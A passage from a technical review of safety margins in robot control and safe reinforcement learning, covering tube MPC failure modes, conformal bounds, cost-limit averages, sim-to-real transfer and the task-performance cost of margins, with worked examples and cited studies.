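Repeated updates also raise the total chance of approving an unsafe policy, because each test adds to it. Dejavu therefore caps this total and divides it among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half the total, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so that the shares add up to one. With a cap of 5%, the tenth test is allowed only a 0.045% chance of approving an unsafe policy and needs correspondingly more data. The actual method saves data by reusing the recorded runs for the next candidate when it rejects a policy,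 and by passing that test's share on to the next test when it approves one.

The weights are the main practical difficulty. If the new policy makes the chosen commands 5% more likely at each step, the weight after 100 steps is 131, and a few runs dominate the average. Dejavu therefore caps the weights, which keeps the calculation stable but makes the estimated cost too low whenever the cap takes effect. The capped weights should average 1, so a lower average shows that this has happened. To keep the weights small, engineers can penalise the new policy in training for departing from the old one. Large improvements then take several steps, each with its own test. The method cannot test a command that the old policy never uses, so it does not work with an old controller that always gives the same command in the same situation.

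The new policy must also not have been trained or selected with data from the policy now in service, because it would then look safer on that data than it is. SOOPER, by contrast, learns from every run but has to rely on its model of the robot. Dejavu needs no such model, but it needs a safe policy at the start, a log of the probability of every command, and a cost that never exceeds a known maximum. So far, the evidence comes from three benchmarks with deliberately miscalibrated simulators, including the comparison with SPiDR mentioned earlier. In all of them, another simulator stands in for the real system.

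## When do margins fail?

Every margin depends on assumptions about the robot, its surroundings and the program that uses the margin. Any of these assumptions can become false after the robot has passed its tests. Some dangers are also unrelated to how strict the limit is.

### The bound is too small or out of date

Engineers measure a disturbance bound on a particular day, with a particular load and floor. The planner keeps using that bound even if the robot later carries something heavier or its gears wear, so the margin may become too small.

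In the corridor example, a one-step error of 0.02 m and a contraction factor of 0.8 gave a margin of 0.10 m on the 1 m limit. If the one-step error can be 0.04 m, the tube extends 0.20 m either side of the plan and the robot can end up 1.10 m from the centre line. The same happens if the one-step error is 0.02 m but the controller removes only a tenth of the error per step, a contraction factor of 0.9. A heavy load could cause this if it made the wheels deliver only half of each correction.

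| Real one-step error (m) | Real contraction factor | Real tube (m) | Furthest from the centre line (m) | Steps before the robot can leave the 0.10 m tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 | never |
| 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.05 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 1.03 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 3 |

The tube grows in proportion to the one-step error. A mistake in the contraction factor matters more the closer the factor is to 1. Raising it by 0.01 widens the tube by 5% at 0.80 and by 25% at 0.95. A numerical example in *Explicit Bounds on the Hausdorff Distance for Truncated mRPI Sets* (2025) has state limits of ±2 and a factor of 0.891, for which the simple formula gives a tube radius of 0.65. A factor of 0.92 would give 0.88. Overestimating the disturbance only makes the bound larger, but underestimating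 it makes the bound invalid. Engineers can check the contraction factor by pushing the robot off its plan and recording how quickly it returns.

Conformal bounds also lose their guarantee when new errors come from a different distribution than the calibration errors. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tested such bounds under conditions that differed from calibration, and nearly all of them fell short of their 90% coverage target. A robust variant tolerates a change in the error distribution of less than 0.1 in total variation distance, but the actual change was much larger in every case.

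*Safety Beyond the Training Data* bounds the loss of coverage when the errors change gradually across states and commands. If the error distribution changes by at most $\epsilon$ per unit of distance, coverage falls by at most about $2\epsilon$ times the average distance to the calibration points, with nearby points counting more. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and an average distance of 0.5, a 95% bound still covers at least 90% of cases. The formula does not account for wear, because a worn gearbox changes the errors even at states the robot has visited many times, where this distance is close to zero.

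One remedy is to adjust the bound based on the robot's past performance, as adaptive conformal methods do. The controller in *Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* enlarges its disturbance set when the robot breaks a limit, rather than when a prediction error exceeds the bound. If the average violation rate gets too high, it switches to the largest disturbance set that engineers consider possible and requires the next state to meet the limit for every disturbance in that set. This suits limits that the robot is allowed to break occasionally. If the limit prevents collisions with a wall or a person, the set should instead grow after a harmless event, such as a prediction error larger than the bound.

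### The error is not a bounded addition to the model

Tube MPC assumes that the error added to the model's prediction at each step stays within a fixed bound. This works poorly when a robot makes contact. Suppose the simulated floor is 5 mm lower than the real one and a robot's foot comes down at 1 m/s. The real foot stops 5 ms before the simulated one. During that time their heights differ by at most 5 mm, but their speeds differ by 1 m/s. A fixed bound that covers this would allow a 1 m/s error at every step, even when the foot is in the air, and probably no plan would satisfy the tightened constraints. Engineers can use a separate bound for steps near contact, or have the robot slow down before it touches anything.

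Delay makes the error depend on earlier commands. With $K = -1$, the corridor robot corrects its whole error at once, but if each correction arrives one step late, a single push of 0.02 m produces errors of 0.02, 0.02, 0, −0.02, −0.02, 0 and then 0.02 again. The robot swings from side to side indefinitely, and badly timed pushes can make the swing grow without limit. The gentler controller with $K = -0.2$ stays within its 0.10 m margin despite the delay. It is best to build a known delay into the nominal model by including pending commands in the state.

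A planner that checks limits only at its own time steps can also miss violations between them. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes how a disturbance just after a plan begins can push a mobile robot over the boundary before the planner runs again. The usual fix is a tracking controller that runs more often than the planner.

Margins can fail when the motors are too weak to make the corrections the tracking controller needs. The corridor robot's motors can move it 0.05 m per step, and the planner uses up to 0.03 m of that. Suppose a sloping floor pushes the robot 0.03 m per step to the left while the plan moves it 0.03 m per step to the right, leaving 0.02 m per step for corrections. The tube formula predicts that the error will settle at 0.15 m. But once the error passes 0.10 m, the motors are at their limit and it grows by 0.01 m per step, reaching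 0.30 m twenty steps later.

Some errors grow with the command, and engineers can account for them by adding a fixed amount to the margin, based on the largest command. *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptical Orbits* (Iskender, 2026) does this for a simulated spacecraft approaching another in orbit around Mars. Uncertainty about the spacecraft's mass makes each thrust up to 5% too strong or too weak. The largest thrust changes the speed by 5 m/s along each axis and the controller acts every 200 s, so the position can be off by 50 m or more after one step, in a corridor that extends 500 m to either side. The margin includes this error even when the thrusters barely fire.

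A margin can also fail when an error enters somewhere the calculation leaves out. *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (2026) computes a tube for a motorised pointing mount on the assumption that every error acts as an acceleration. Sensor errors and linearisation error would need their own terms, and the data used to learn the disturbances do not prove that the physical mount meets the assumption.

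A policy can also be safe on a simplified model and unsafe on the full robot. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) studied this in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* for robots such as drones, whose movement through space depends on their tilt. They trained a policy on a reduced model that contains only position and speed and assumes the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. On the full drone, a low-level controller takes time to produce the tilt, and until then the thrust points in the wrong direction.

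If the policy stays safe for a whole run on the reduced model with probability at least $1-\delta$, then the probability on the full model is at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta D)$$

$e_0$ is the initial difference between actual and commanded tilt, and $D$ limits the total change in commanded tilt over the run. $\alpha$ is the fraction of the tilt error that remains after each step, and $\beta$ is how much new error a change of command causes. $L$ is how much the probabilities of the next position and speed can change per unit of tilt error.

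The last term is a margin on a probability. Suppose $L$ is 0.01 per radian, $e_0 = 0$, $\beta = 1$ and the commanded tilt changes by 0.6 rad in total, about a 17° tilt and back. With $\alpha = 0.8$ the term is 3%, so a policy must be safe in 98% of runs on the reduced model to guarantee 95% on the full one. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the term is 6%, and even a policy that never fails on the reduced model has no 95% guarantee on the full one. Rabiei and colleagues suggest compensating with a stricter training limit, but a better low-level controller may be the only solution.

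The theory was tested on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, with its goal exactly on the edge of the safe region so that the constraint was binding. The experiment varied the speed and damping of the low-level controller and ran 100 starting conditions for each setting. The drone left the safe region only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped, where the tilt errors were largest. The other settings had no failures, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The experiment supports the trend but does not test the formula, because the simulated drone's motion has no random noise. Without noise, even a tiny tilt error makes the total variation distance 1, so no finite $L$ exists.

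### The tightened problem has no solution

Model errors or outside disturbances may leave a planning problem with no solution at the next step even though it has one now, as *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) explains. The controller then has no command to send. According to *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025), such failures are to be expected when a controller with a linear model runs a nonlinear machine.

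Some ways of computing a margin also make it too wide. Iskender's method tracks each component of the error separately and adds up absolute values, which is simple but ignores errors that cancel. Suppose that at each step a robot's position error grows by 0.1 times its speed error, while the tracking controller reduces the speed error by the position error plus 0.3 times the speed error. The real error shrinks by about 10% per step, but the bound computed from absolute values grows by 20% per step until no plan can meet the tightened limits. Iskender therefore checks beforehand that the bound converges for the given orbit.

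Suppose the corridor robot plans to be 0.98 m from the centre line after the next step, but an unexpected push of 0.08 m puts it at 1.06 m. Its next planned position must be within 0.98 m of the line, and the motors can move it only 0.05 m, so no plan meets the limits.

Many controllers then soften the limits, penalizing the planner for the amount, called slack, by which it exceeds them. In the corridor, a high penalty would drive the robot back at full power, to 1.01 m after one step and 0.96 m after two. *BP-MPC* (2023) states that, when the original problem has a solution, softening does not change the plan if the penalty per unit of slack exceeds every Lagrange multiplier of the softened limits. The multiplier is how much the planner's score would improve per metre if the limit were looser. If the robot gains 3 points per metre by moving closer to the wall, a penalty of 5 points per metre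 keeps it within the limit, but a penalty of 2 lets it cross the limit even though safe plans exist.

Another option is to keep following the last valid plan, as the controller in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) does. If the old plan in the corridor ran along its tightened limits, the tracking controller would bring the robot to 1.03, 1.002 and 0.98 m over the next three steps. This is slower than the softened plan because the controller removes only a fifth of the error at each step. The old plan also doesn't account for changes since it was made, such as a person stepping into the corridor.

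*Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) uses a similar fallback in a situation where it does not weaken the guarantee. Its controller updates its model while running, and if an update makes the new problem unsolvable, it returns to a backup problem that is certain to have a solution. This works because the earlier assumptions still hold, which is no longer the case after a push larger than the disturbance bound.

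Stopping is the simplest response, but the robot needs room to stop. The planner can reserve that room by ending every plan with the robot at a standstill. Drones and balancing robots need a different safe final state, such as hovering or standing upright.

Iskender's controller can switch from its planner to a simple linear controller, limited to what the thrusters can deliver, and the switch shows operators that the guarantee no longer holds. At the edge of the conditions the design allows for, a tube of constant width led to about 3.4 times as many switches and about 3.5 times as many violations as a tube that widens along the plan. An unnecessarily wide margin can therefore make a robot less safe, because the robot switches away from its planner more often. The tested controller left out the terminal set that the proof of recursive feasibility requires, because the solver could not handle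 it exactly.

### The limit is on an average

Tightening a limit on expected cost lowers the average, but severe runs can become rarer without becoming milder. For example, a policy averages 10 unsafe steps per run if one run in ten has 100 and the rest have none. If engineers tighten the limit to 5, a policy that has a 100-step run once in twenty still passes. A limit of $d$ guarantees only that at most a fraction $d/c$ of runs cost $c$ or more. With $d = 5$, up to 10% of runs can have 50 or more unsafe steps, and lowering that bound to 0.1% would take a limit of 0.05.

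Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a metric that separates long violations from short ones. For each run $\tau$ it takes the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps, $d_\tau^{\max}$, and divides it by the run's length $l_\tau$. It then takes the largest value in each batch $D$ of training runs and averages over the batches:

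$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\Big]$$

The metric's name stands for expected maximum consecutive cost steps. Eckel and colleagues compared training algorithms on simulated tasks in which a point moves towards the centre of a forbidden circle, in runs of up to 50 steps. On the hardest task, two algorithms, CPO and WCSAC, were each unsafe in 11% of all training steps. In the last third of training, the metric averaged 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC over the worst tenth of the batches, or 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a row. WCSAC is designed to limit the cost of the worse half of runs, but this did not prevent long violations.

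An unsafe policy can also have a low value on the metric. A third algorithm, TRPO-Lag, had the lowest values late in training on three of the tasks, about 0.2, because it cut straight through the forbidden circle in about nine steps. Its final cost was about 9, above the limit of 5. Engineers should therefore check both the metric and the total cost. The metric also gives a step that violates the constraint by 1 cm the same weight as one that violates it by 1 m.

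An implementation can also introduce an average that is not in the theorem. Rabiei and colleagues' theorem requires the expected number of unsafe steps per run to be at most $\delta$, which they set to 0.025. Their training program divides the number of unsafe steps by the length of the run before comparing it with $\delta$. For runs of 200 steps, this permits an average of about five unsafe steps per run, 200 times what the theorem allows.

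Mestres and colleagues instead limit the probability that a run becomes unsafe, through a cumulative constraint on this cost per step:

$$c(s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\delta}{T+1}\big(e^{-h(s)} - 1\big) & \text{if } s \text{ is safe} \\[2mm] 1 - \dfrac{\delta}{T+1} & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

The expected total over the $T+1$ steps of a run must be at most zero. The function $h(s)$ is larger further inside the safe set. A safe step subtracts a small amount from the total, and an unsafe step adds almost 1. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 500 steps, a completely safe run subtracts at most 0.05, so it takes at least twenty such runs to offset one unsafe step. Because the amount subtracted falls to zero where $h(s)$ is zero, the constraint also encourages the policy to stay away from the edge of the safe set.

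The probability limit follows exactly only if all steps count equally. Mestres and colleagues used a discount factor below 1 because it worked better, but this gives later failures less weight. For 500-step runs, their formula raises a permitted failure rate of 5% to 6.5% at a discount factor of 0.999 and gives no guarantee at 0.99. Dividing the credit by 1.3 at 0.999, or by 30 at 0.99, would tighten the constraint enough to restore the 5% limit.

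Tests of the method used a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone. The humanoid had to walk with limited tilt and its base at least 0.67 m above the ground, squat without sinking below 0.4 m, and crawl with its base and head no higher than 0.2 m. In simulation, its policies broke these limits in far fewer runs than policies from standard training, and earned similar rewards in walking. For squatting, a standard method with a safety penalty did about as well, but only with the right penalty weight, which depends on the task. The drone flew to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The policies then ran on the real machines without further training, and the drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

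Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet some assumptions of their proofs, including the number of simulated runs per policy update. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, bounded samples of size 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1% chance of error per update, their formula requires about 350 million runs per update. The bias of their cost estimates determines the margin, but they have no tight limit on that bias. The method worked on the tasks tested, but its failure probability on the real robots remains unproven.

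A limit on the probability of failure counts a brief slip the same as a fall. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to five runs in a hundred may end in a fall. Engineers who want to limit severity need a penalty that grows with the size of the violation, or a safety filter that acts on the robot itself.

### Training finds a route that the real robot cannot take

Margins keep a robot away from specified limits. Training in simulation can also lead it into states that break none of these limits but that the real robot cannot recover from. For example, the wheeled robot's shortest route might cross a patch of soft ground that the simulator treats as firm. The route stays metres from every wall, so a distance margin does not affect it, and the real robot gets stuck. SPiDR's penalty would not help either if all its simulators left out the soft ground.

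In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) constructed a five-state example in which the best policy in simulation passes through such a state. They also observed the problem on a Franka arm with a multi-fingered hand, in eight tasks such as picking up a credit card and screwing in a light bulb. For each task, they trained a base policy to imitate 90 to 170 human demonstrations on the real robot, then improved it in simulation with several methods.

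| Method | Average success in simulation | Average success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Further training without constraints | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for departing from the demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Small corrections to the base policy | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Support constraint | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| Support constraint with small corrections | 76.2% | 89.9% |

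Unconstrained training raised success in simulation and halved it in reality. The light-bulb policy succeeded in 99.8% of simulated runs but only three of eight real ones, because it twisted so hard that it pulled the lamp's stand off the table. In a task that involved pushing a ball, the hand learned to strike the table and trap the ball in a way that worked only in the simulator. A cap on contact force might have prevented some of this, but someone would have had to foresee the behaviour. (The low simulated success of the base policy reflects the simulator's wider range of starting positions and physical parameters.)

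A support constraint restricts a policy to actions that the base policy could produce in the same situation. Yu and colleagues use a base policy network that turns random numbers into arm and finger movements. They freeze it and train a small second policy to choose those numbers. The robot can then combine the faster or more precise movements from its demonstrations, but it cannot hit the table in a way that the base policy could not. The version with small corrections loosens the constraint slightly to improve precision.

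A penalty for departing from the demonstrations is harder to set. In a cube-pickup task, a weak penalty allowed a dangerous strategy, and a strong one preserved the base policy's mistakes. The best compromise reached 60% success on the real robot, compared with 100% for the support constraint with corrections.

The method depends on what the demonstrations contain. A policy trained to grasp bottles learned in simulation to pick up a carrot, with 67% success, but one trained to grasp cups failed because it had never learned to pinch. The constraint also allows any movement the network can produce, and nobody knows whether those movements are safe in an unfamiliar situation. The real-robot experiments ran 8 to 24 trials per task and measured success but did not count violated limits. A support constraint may therefore keep a robot out of the soft ground if the demonstrators drove around it,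 but the robot still needs a margin at the wall.

### Signs to watch on the robot

Many of these failures show up in the robot's records before they cause an accident.

| What to record | Sign that the margin may be failing |
|---|---|
| One-step prediction errors | More errors exceed the bound than its coverage allows, or their average drifts away from zero |
| Distance between robot and plan | The robot stays near the same edge of its tube |
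| Planner results | The planner uses slack or a fallback more often |
| Motor commands | Corrections use up the reserve |
| Unsafe steps in each run | The longest unbroken series grows while the total stays the same |
| States visited | The robot is far from its calibration data or demonstrations |

If a bound covers 99.5% of steps, errors should exceed it about five times in 1,000 steps. Exceeding it fifteen times is a reason to measure again, although one slippery patch can also cause several failures in a row. A drift in the average error can show a problem earlier. If the corridor robot's errors average 0.01 m to one side, it settles 0.05 m off its plan and has used half its margin before any error exceeds the bound.

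Some monitors give a whole run a single score. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes one for two-armed robots that needs no examples of failure. It smooths an anomaly score over the latest 50 samples, takes the highest value in the run, and raises an alarm if that maximum exceeds a quantile of the maxima from normal runs. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 40 runs a day, operators should expect about two false alarms a day. Wear and sensor drift change this rate, so the threshold needs refitting in long-term use. Engineers should keep the original calibration for comparison, because refitting the threshold to a slowly wearing robot will make the wear count as normal.

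A warning system can also miss a kind of failure that its data did not contain. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested a system with a permitted miss rate of 5% on a robot that could start in either half of a room. When 25% or 50% of the collected runs began in the upper half, the miss rate stayed near 5% no matter how often the robot later started there. When none did, the miss rate rose as the robot started there more often. Engineers can fill some of these gaps in the data by deliberately causing failures at low speed, for example with a slippery mat or an extra load.

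## How much task performance does a margin cost?

A larger margin protects the robot when its error bound is too small, but it also rules out plans and policies that the robot could otherwise use. The loss in task performance can range from none to total. For a limit on accumulated cost, the loss has a simple upper bound.

### An upper bound for cost limits

Suppose engineers tighten a cost limit $d$ by a margin $\kappa$, and have a safe fallback policy whose expected cost $c_0$ is well below the limit. Let $J^\star$ be the reward of the best policy under the original limit and $J_0$ the reward of the fallback. The best policy may now cost too much, but the engineers can mix the two. Before each run they toss a weighted coin, which picks the fallback with probability $\eta$ and the best policy otherwise. The expected cost of the mixture is at most

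$$(1-\eta)\,d + \eta\,c_0 = d - \eta\,(d - c_0)$$

so it meets the tightened limit if $\eta = \kappa/(d-c_0)$. Its expected reward is the weighted average of the two rewards. The best policy under the tightened limit does at least as well, so the margin loses at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{d-c_0}\,\big(J^\star - J_0\big)$$

With $d = 25$, a fallback cost of 5 and $\kappa = 4$, the fraction is $4/(25 - 5)$, so the margin reduces reward by at most 20% of the difference between the best policy's reward and the fallback's. If those rewards are 100 and 40, the loss is at most 12.

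*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) uses this mixture in a simpler problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses one action and has a safe action available from the start. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022), which studies learning from recorded data, also gives a loss in the form of the margin divided by the room that some policy leaves below the limit.

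The possible loss depends as much on that room as on the margin. If the fallback's cost were 20 instead of 5, the robot could lose 80% of the difference with the same margin. The theoretical margins for simulator error use up the room quickly. With an error of 0.001 per step, the tight version of the simulation lemma requires a margin of 9.0, and the bound on the loss is 45%. With an error of 0.0025, the margin is 19.8 and the bound is 99%, so the robot might do hardly better than its fallback.

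The bound compares policies under the same dynamics, so it does not include reward lost in moving a policy from the simulator to the robot. It also applies only to limits on an average. A robot that must stay 0.6 m from a wall in every run cannot stop at 0.5 m in half of its runs and at 0.7 m in the rest, even though those distances average 0.6 m.

Finally, the bound assumes that training can choose any policy. In theory, some single policy has the same expected reward and cost as the coin toss, but a neural network trained in small steps may not find it. Under a strict limit, training may produce few safe runs to learn from, and the robot can end up hardly moving. The race car policy that As and colleagues trained with a cost limit of 0 never met that limit, and the block-assembling arms of Kataoka and colleagues stopped learning when the force cap was too low. Engineers who have both a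 fast policy and a fallback can always toss the coin, so if retraining loses more performance than the bound allows for those two policies, the problem is in the training.

### The price of the limit

Many training algorithms for constrained problems replace the limit with a price $\lambda$ on cost, called the Lagrange multiplier, and look for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big)$$

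The optimal multiplier $\lambda^\star$ measures how much reward engineers would gain by slightly loosening the limit, or lose by slightly tightening it, per unit of change in the limit. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), a positive multiplier means the limit binds, and a multiplier of zero means the best policy meets the limit with room to spare. In the second case, a small margin doesn't reduce reward.

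The multiplier $\lambda^\star$ gives the task performance lost per unit of tightening only near the current limit. Because engineers can mix policies, each further unit of tightening reduces performance by at least as much as the one before. The first unit might only make the robot slow down beside one obstacle, while later units make it give up shortcuts. Multiplying $\lambda^\star$ by the margin therefore gives the minimum loss, and the mixing bound gives the maximum. If $\lambda^\star$ is 0.5 in the example above, a margin of 4 reduces performance by between 2 and 12.

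Training provides an estimate of the rate at which tightening the limit reduces task performance, with no extra work. The usual algorithms raise $\lambda$ while the policy's cost is above the limit and lower it while the cost is below, so the value at which $\lambda$ settles approximates $\lambda^\star$. If $\lambda$ keeps oscillating, its average over the last part of training is a better estimate. In the robust problems that Ganguly studied, where reward and cost can have different worst-case models, the multiplier does not measure this rate.

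### Slower motion and lost plans

An MPC solver also produces a multiplier for each limit at each planned step, in units such as points per metre. The multiplier is zero in open space, where a margin leaves the plan unchanged. Near an obstacle, the robot has to take a longer path or slow down, but the loss in performance is often small. Suppose a pillar stands in the middle of a 10 m route and the planner has enlarged it to a circle of radius 0.30 m. Adding another 10 cm of margin lengthens the shortest path by 1.4 cm, from 10.018 m to 10.032 m.

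Margins on speed or commands reduce performance more. The sideways force a car needs in a bend grows with the square of its speed, so reserving 5% of the grip makes the car 2.5% slower there. In the corridor example, the motors could move the robot 0.05 m sideways per step, but a planner with a fixed margin could use only 0.03 m, so moving 0.6 m sideways would take 20 steps instead of 12. With margins that grow along the plan, the robot can use the full 0.05 m for the first command of every new plan, so replanning recovers much of the lost time.

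Margins also shrink the feasible region. With a ten-step horizon, the corridor robot could start up to 0.75 m from the centre line without margins but only 0.55 m with them. In a narrow passage, the region can disappear. Suppose a robot 0.30 m wide must keep 0.20 m clear on each side while passing through a doorway 0.90 m wide. It has 0.20 m of sideways freedom, and a margin of $m$ metres on each side reduces this to $0.20 - 2m$ metres.

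| Margin on each side (m) | Sideways freedom left (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | The robot passes |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | The robot passes |
| 0.09 | 0.02 | The robot passes |
| 0.11 | none | The planner finds no path |

Travel time hardly changes up to a margin of 9 cm. At 11 cm, the robot has to find another door or give up. The multiplier does not predict this, because it measures the effect of small changes to the current path. Tightening a limit on average cost causes no such sudden change as long as the fallback still meets the limit, but a robot cannot mix a path through the door with a path around it.

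Compton and colleagues' simulated hopper had this problem at a gap too narrow for its fixed-width tube. To get through, it needed either a low speed limit everywhere or a tube that narrows as the robot slows down.

Legged robots often have little room for safety margins. Katayama, Takasugi and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying Model-Based Locomotion by Zero-order Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, computed margins from the predicted uncertainty of the robot's state. They softened the limits on the state so that large margins would not make the problem unsolvable, and they note that engineers may also have to cap the margins. They also had to tune the assumed noise to keep the margins moderate, instead of matching it to the robot's actual noise. This keeps the planner running, but the margins then depend more on what the solver can handle than on how large the error is.

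### A balancing robot with and without margins

Fici and colleagues tested whether a margin reduces the number of falls that a two-wheeled balancing robot can prevent. They estimated the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the robot returns to standing upright, for three controllers. The first was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a fixed feedback rule without planning, with its voltage clipped to the motor's limit. The others were ordinary MPC and MPC with the growing tube described earlier.

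The researchers compared the three controllers in simulation with a nonlinear model. They drew 5,000 starting states with speeds of up to 1 m/s, tilts of up to 1.5 rad (86°) and tilt rates of up to 1.5 rad/s, and simulated 20 seconds from each. A run counted as a recovery once the robot entered a small region around the upright position from which they had proved it would settle. All three controllers recovered from 58.48% of the starts.

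The margin therefore did not reduce the number of recoveries, but the test could hardly have shown a reduction. The tube starts at zero width, so the first command of every plan could use the full 2.2 V. The limits on speed (0.5 m/s) and tilt (0.75 rad) were also soft, and three quarters of the sampled region lies outside them. More than half of the recoveries must therefore have started beyond the limits, where a planner with hard limits would have found no plan. The researchers reported recoveries but not how often each controller broke the speed and tilt limits, so the comparison does not show how the margin helped either.

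The real-robot tests covered only LQR, in two runs. The robot recovered from voltage pulses of up to 1.4 V while driving at 0.5 m/s and fell under the same pulses at 1.0 m/s. Both outcomes agree with the simulated region, but they don't measure how much a margin reduces task performance.

### Worst-case and probabilistic margins on walking robots

Ordinary MPC has no margin. Robust MPC, such as tube MPC, sizes its margin for the worst disturbance at every step, while stochastic MPC sizes it so that the limit holds with a chosen probability. For the corridor robot, the worst-case margin was 10 cm, but the error would exceed a margin of about 4.5 cm on a given side only 1% of the time.

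In *Stochastic and Robust MPC for Bipedal Locomotion*, Gazar, Khadiv and colleagues (2020) compared all three on a simulated Talos humanoid walking down a narrow hallway. The robot's centre of mass had to stay within 4 cm of the middle of the hallway. At each 0.1 s planning step, a random disturbance shifted the centre of mass by up to 1.6 mm and changed its speed by up to 1.6 cm/s. They simulated 200 walks for each setting and counted violations only at 2.7 s into the walk.

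Ordinary MPC broke the limit most often, and tube MPC never did. Stochastic MPC also had no violations when its permitted risk was 1% or less, and its average tracking error, measured as a weighted sum of squares, was lower than tube MPC's. With no violations in 200 walks, the true violation rate at the moment measured could still be as high as 1.5%.

Part of the difference in performance may come from how much of the foot each method could use for balance. The robot balances by shifting the pressure under its foot, which can move 5 cm to either side. Tube MPC reserved 2.25 cm of that on each side for the tracking controller, while stochastic MPC reserved none. The disturbances were also random and centred on zero, which suits a probabilistic margin. If an unmodelled load always pushed the robot to the left, it would need something closer to the worst-case margin.

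The same group later simulated a quadruped, Solo, on small stepping stones (Gazar, Khadiv and colleagues, 2023, *Multi-contact Stochastic Predictive Control for Legged Robots with Contact Locations Uncertainty*). They ran 500 simulations with random disturbances for each of two gaits, a trot and a faster bound. A run succeeded if the feet landed within the stones.

| Controller | Success, trot | Success, bound | Extra tracking cost, trot | Extra tracking cost, bound |
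|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPC | 51.0% | 52.4% | 0 | 0 |
| MPC with a 3 cm margin set by hand | 85.4% | 67% | 0.3% | 0 |
| Stochastic MPC | 100% | 100% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The researchers tried hand-set margins from 1 to 3 cm and chose 3 cm because it was the first value that changed the plans. It worked much better for the trot than for the bound, so someone would have to tune it again for every motion. The stochastic margin was computed from the predicted spread of the foot positions and grew along each plan, with a target of 99% success. (The paper's introduction gives the hand-set margin a failure rate of 47.6%, but its own results imply about 24%.)

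The 1% applies only to plans without disturbances. With disturbances, too many runs failed without the stochastic margin for a fair comparison of costs. The researchers also ran each gait in a more detailed simulator that includes the mass of the legs, and only stochastic MPC completed the motion.

Katayama and colleagues compared four controllers in 20 random environments for each of two robots. A six-legged robot with wheels had to climb stairs using height estimates that were off by up to 4 cm, and a miniature humanoid had to cross rough ground that it could not see. The controller whose margins accounted for uncertain contact times succeeded most often. Simpler stochastic margins grew so large that the solver had difficulty, while hand-set margins and no margins led to hard collisions. The researchers ran only the best controller on the real six-legged robot, and it took 29 ms per plan,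 versus 26 ms for ordinary MPC.

### Lap times in racing

*Disturbance-aware minimum-time planning strategies for motorsport vehicles with probabilistic safety certificates* (2025) planned the fastest line through one sector of a race track with margins for random disturbances. A margin at the track edge made the planned sector time 1.66% longer, and a margin on tyre grip made it 0.79% longer. Using both made it 2.57% longer, slightly more than the sum of the separate increases.

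*Parsimonious disturbance-aware minimum-time planning with parametric uncertainty* (2026) also tested in simulation whether a car could follow such plans. An MPC controller drove the car under random disturbances through a sector with a planned time of 10.50 s. A run failed if the car stayed at its grip limit for more than 0.10 s. Without a margin, 11.1% of runs succeeded. A grip margin for disturbances to the car's motion raised this to 34.5% and added a median of 120 ms to the sector time. Extending the margin to cover errors in the car's parameters raised the success rate to 58.5% and the added time to 170 ms. The planner saved time by applying the margin at only 34.3% of the points on the track.

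The time lost to the margin is small compared with the failures it prevents. If a failed attempt takes as long as a clean one and the driver keeps trying until one succeeds, a clean sector takes nine attempts on average without a margin, or about 95 s of driving. With the larger margin, it takes 1.7 attempts, or about 18 s. But 41.5% of runs still failed with that margin, so it was not large by the standards of tube MPC.

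Human drivers also benefited from a grip margin. In *On Disturbance-Aware Minimum-Time Trajectory Planning*, Masoni, Palermo and colleagues (2025) asked two professional drivers to follow three planned lines in a driving simulator. The line without margins gave the fastest laps but took the most steering effort of the three. The line with a grip margin was only slightly slower and took much less steering, while the line with a margin to the track edge gave longer laps and took the least steering. Without a line to follow, the drivers were slower and steered more. Two drivers are too few to separate the effect of the line from personal style.

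### When a margin costs nothing or helps

A stricter plan may be faster in practice if the robot can't follow the fastest plan from simulation. For example, a car that brakes too late leaves its line and loses more time than it gained. Similarly, SPiDR's race car lost no reward on hardware because its slower policies stopped at the goal instead of overshooting it.

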